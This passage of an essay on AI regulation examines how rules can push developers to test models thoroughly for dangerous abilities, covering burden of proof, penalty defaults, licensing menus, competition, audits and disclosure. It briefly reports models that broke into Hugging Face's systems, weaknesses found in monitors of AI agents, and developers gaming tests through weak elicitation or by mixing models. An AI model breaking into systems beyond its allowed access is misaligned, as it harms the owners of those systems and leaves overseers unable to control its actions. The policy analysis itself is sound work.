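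The strict rule cuts the chance of releasing a dangerous model without safeguards from 40% to 10%. Some danger remains because the heavy test misses the ability in one in five models that have it. After a null result from that test, the chance that the ability is present is still one in six. In the earlier table of losses, open release was the best choice only if that chance was below about 6%. A regulator with those losses should accept a null result from the heavy test only if the ability had less than about a 24% chance of being present before the test.

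A developer that is more than about 94% sure its model has the ability will skip the heavy test and install the safeguards, because testing would cost it more than 20 on average. That is a good outcome, since the model almost certainly needs the safeguards. A developer that is much less sure will also skip the test if safeguards are cheap enough, which at even odds means they cost less than about 8. The public gets the protection, but nobody learns whether the model is close to the next threshold, where the safeguards may not be enough.

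A developer might also test hard because a missed danger would hurt it later. In the example, it would choose the heavy test even under the lenient rule if it expected to lose more than about 33 from each ability it missed. If a missed ability does 100 of harm, the developer would have to expect to bear about a third of it, which seems unlikely for the worst cases. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source.

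A safety margin can also reward effort if it narrows as testing gets more thorough. Suppose the margin is 30 points after one staff-week of testing and 5 points after eight, so the highest passing score rises from 20 to 45. A model that scores 25 after one staff-week fails, but the same model passes if it scores 40 after eight. The developer then has a reason to keep testing. However, the regulator has to know roughly how much extra effort adds to the score and be able to check that the developer made the effort.

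### Penalty defaults

The strict rule resembles what Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner called a "penalty default" in contract law. Courts often fill a gap in a contract with whatever most people would have agreed to. In 1989, Ayres and Gertner argued that courts should sometimes choose a term that one side dislikes, so that this side has a reason to speak up before signing. They generally wanted the penalty to fall on the better-informed party.

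The classic example is the English case *Hadley v. Baxendale* (1854). A mill stood idle because its crankshaft had broken, and the carrier taking the shaft to be copied delivered it late. The miller sued for lost profits. The court held that a carrier isn't liable for unusual losses it wasn't told about. A miller who wants to recover such losses therefore has to tell the carrier how much a delay would cost, and the carrier can then take more care or charge more.

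Presuming that a model has a dangerous ability works similarly, because the developer can avoid the safeguards only by producing evidence. But the miller already knew how much a delay would cost him, whereas a developer has to pay to learn what its model can do, so the default has to burden the developer more than testing does. The developer can also get the null result it wants by testing badly, so a penalty default works only if somebody can tell a thorough test from a weak one.

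### When can the burden move to the developer?

Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) ask in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* which requirements a regulator could enforce this way. In their model, the regulator sees only a system's outputs, not its weights or training methods. A company pays a fee to enter the market and picks a license from a menu. Each license sets how much the company can earn, up to a cap, based on how its system performs in testing.

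A good menu offers every company that meets the requirement at least one license worth more than the fee, but offers the others none, so they choose to stay out. For example, one of the experiments uses a fee of 15 and a cap of 250. Suppose a license pays 250 if the system passes a test and nothing otherwise. This license keeps violators out if they pass at most 6% of the time, since 6% of 250 is 15. As in Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's method, the company bears the burden of proof.

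The main theorem is that a good menu exists if and only if every random mixture of failing results also fails, and results exactly on the borderline also count as failing. Mathematicians call a set of probability distributions with these properties a credal set.

A single limit passes this check. If the limit on successful attacks is 5%, mixing a model that succeeds 6% of the time with one that succeeds 8% of the time gives a rate between 6% and 8%, which is still over the limit.

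A checklist that tests each limit separately usually doesn't meet this standard. Suppose the limit is 5% for both hacking and biology. Model A succeeds at 8% of hacking tasks and no biology tasks, and Model B does the reverse, so each one fails. A developer that sends every request to A or B at random shows 4% on both tests and passes, although it has made neither model safer. If the regulator rejects that result, it must also reject a single model that scores 4% on both, because the evidence looks identical. In a simulation with three forbidden patterns of results, a company that mixed them equally got a license from a regulator that checked each pattern separately, but not from one that checked against all the mixtures.

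Singh and colleagues suggest two ways around this. The regulator can forbid every mixture of failing results, which here means that the two rates must add up to less than 5%. That stops the trick but also excludes the honest model with 4% on both. Alternatively, the regulator can replace the checklist with one weighted score, which is easier to enforce but lets a weakness in one area offset a strength in another. Regulators will face this choice often because developers test for many dangerous abilities at once.

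The theorem covers private information and chance variation in test results, but not under-elicitation. A dangerous model with a poor scaffold can produce the same test results as a harmless one, so no license can exclude the dangerous model while admitting the harmless one.

Shifting the burden can therefore work if the tests reveal what the requirement covers and the failing results meet the mixing condition. For capability tests, someone other than the developer also has to set or check the elicitation. The law could then require a success rate below 5% under a stated procedure, and regulators would have to decide separately how much to worry about abilities the procedure might miss.

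### What competition does to testing

Bova and colleagues model how weaker testing affects what people know about danger. They rank dangers by severity, and their estimate is the most severe one that any test detects. The estimate is never too high because their model leaves out false alarms. Each level of danger has a sensitivity, meaning how readily tests detect an AI model that has reached it. If sensitivity is constant, the estimate settles at a fixed distance below the truth, and halving the sensitivity doubles that distance.

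In their formula, the chance of detection also rises as a model moves further past the threshold. Suppose the 20% and 80% chances in the cost example apply to a model one level past the threshold. For a model two levels past, the light test would find the danger 36% of the time and the heavy test 96% of the time. Light testing can therefore miss a danger until the model is well beyond the threshold.

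In one illustration, danger runs from 0 to 10 and the threshold is 5. With steady testing at all levels, even the weaker test program misses the crossing less than 10% of the time. If there are few tests for dangers above level 6, the weaker program misses it about 40% of the time and the stronger one about 10%.

Bova and colleagues expect competition to produce this kind of gap. The first company to release a model gains users, who attract more users, so developers hurry to match their rivals' expected release dates. In their simulation, spending on new tests falls quickly as models improve. Early tests keep the estimates accurate for a while, but the error grows sharply just past the threshold. Regulators who had come to trust the estimates would be unprepared. But Bova and colleagues assumed the fall in spending, so the simulation shows the effects of such a fall and isn't evidence that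 competition causes one.

Competition can increase spending on safety. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), the firms that build products on a developer's model bear some of the costs of unsafe behavior, so they will pay more for a safer model. Competition among these customers generally raises the developer's investment in safety. Bova and colleagues, however, are concerned with competition among developers. Customers would also probably pay more to prevent behavior that embarrasses them than to prevent a model from helping someone build a weapon.

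Delays can also undermine the strict rule. If the heavy test delays a release long enough to lose the developer 7 in sales, the test costs 20 on average, and the developer gains nothing over installing the safeguards without testing. It would lose fewer sales if its rivals had to meet the same rule.

### Can anyone check the effort?

A developer might spend 4 on a test that looks heavy on paper but finds a present ability only 20% of the time because of poor prompts and inexperienced staff. If the regulator accepts the test as heavy, the strict rule costs this developer 6 on average, compared with 13 for honest testing. If auditors catch one such test in four, the fine has to exceed 28 to make honest testing cheaper. The fine would have to exceed 244 if a finding cost the developer 200 because it led to a ban.

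Published reports sometimes give an auditor little information. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* criticizes Anthropic's reporting on three hacking tests, for which it said only that Claude Opus 4 generally did better than Claude Sonnet 3.7. Sonnet 3.7 had already passed two of them.

Independent evaluators can see much more if they work inside the company. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving them the same access as employees who do similar work, along with the right to publish detailed reports at least every quarter. Inspectors already work on site in nuclear power, banking and meat production. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks testing some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its AI agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. That summer, METR and Redwood Research spent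 six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems, but they couldn't query the model involved.

The proposal focuses on monitoring, internal security and whether models behave as intended, so it would need to be extended to cover elicitation. An evaluator on site could read the failed runs, ask which ideas the testers dropped, and check whether experienced people worked on the "heavy" test. These visits take staff time on both sides and expose trade secrets. Charnock and colleagues suggest standard contracts, supervised access and cooling-off periods before evaluators can work for a competitor.

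When testers are paid for what they find, auditors have less need to check how hard they tried. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes testers who try to get past a model's safeguards. Contractors earn a flat wage plus a bonus for a higher risk score, and members of the public earn money only when they succeed. Testers could be paid the same way for drawing out a dangerous ability. But the developer shouldn't choose those testers, since it could hire weak ones and pay few bonuses.

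### Small developers

Heavy testing costs about the same for any developer. A cost of 5 is 0.5% of revenue for a company that earns 1,000 and 10% for one that earns 50. Under the strict rule, a small developer that expects its model to make a profit of 12 before these costs would drop the model, because testing (13) and safeguards (20) each cost more than that.

Most small developers' models are probably too far below the thresholds to need heavy testing. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* accepts easier tests or weak elicitation as long as the developer is testing fully by the time a model crosses a threshold. Illinois likewise requires yearly audits only of large developers.

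Company size is a poor basis for requiring the testing itself, though, because a small company can download a powerful model and fine-tune it. The government could pay for the test in such cases. With a free heavy test, the small developer's average cost under the strict rule would be 8, low enough for it to go ahead with its model. The subsidy would therefore be useful here, although it made no difference under the lenient rule.

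### When a finding costs too much

Rules that punish developers for what they find can deter them from testing. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2012) models firms that can pay to learn how harmful their products are. If disclosure is voluntary, firms publish good news and hide bad news. Buyers become wary of a silent firm, but they can't be sure it is hiding something, because it may not have tested. If firms must publish everything, tests are worth less to them and fewer firms test. Either law can be better for the public.

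An earlier paper, Shavell's *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (1994), found it desirable to require sellers to disclose what they know. But *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* shows that this requirement no longer gives the best result when owners know more about their assets than buyers do, even before the owners investigate. AI developers are usually in that position, since they trained the model.

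Polinsky and Shavell point out that the problem would disappear if the government could perfectly regulate testing as well as disclosure. Governments already regulate some testing. American bicycle makers, for example, must test their brakes for a 150-pound rider, but not for a heavier one. An effort standard regulates the testing of AI models in the same way, and it too would leave gaps where its requirements end.

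The benefit of letting firms keep quiet also depends on buyers hearing more good news and being able to act on it. Victims of a cyberattack or a biological weapon may never have bought anything from the developer, so they gain much less from that news.

The strict rule already removes much of the reason not to test, because a developer that doesn't test has to install the safeguards anyway. This works only if finding an ability isn't much worse for the developer than not knowing about it. In the example, the developer skips the heavy test if a finding would cost it more than 37.5 in total. A law that banned models with a confirmed ability, but let untested models be sold with safeguards, could easily push the cost above that figure. Anthropic cited a similar problem with its old policy, according to Williams and Freund.

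Developers also worry about the consequences of reporting a finding. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) expects them to be reluctant to reveal test results that point to weak safeguards. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) suggested safe harbors, legal protections for those who report a problem. A safe harbor could protect a developer from fines and lawsuits over the finding itself but leave it liable if it then released the model without safeguards. In the example, the developer would still test as long as fines, lawsuits and lost customers added less than 17.5 to the cost of the safeguards.
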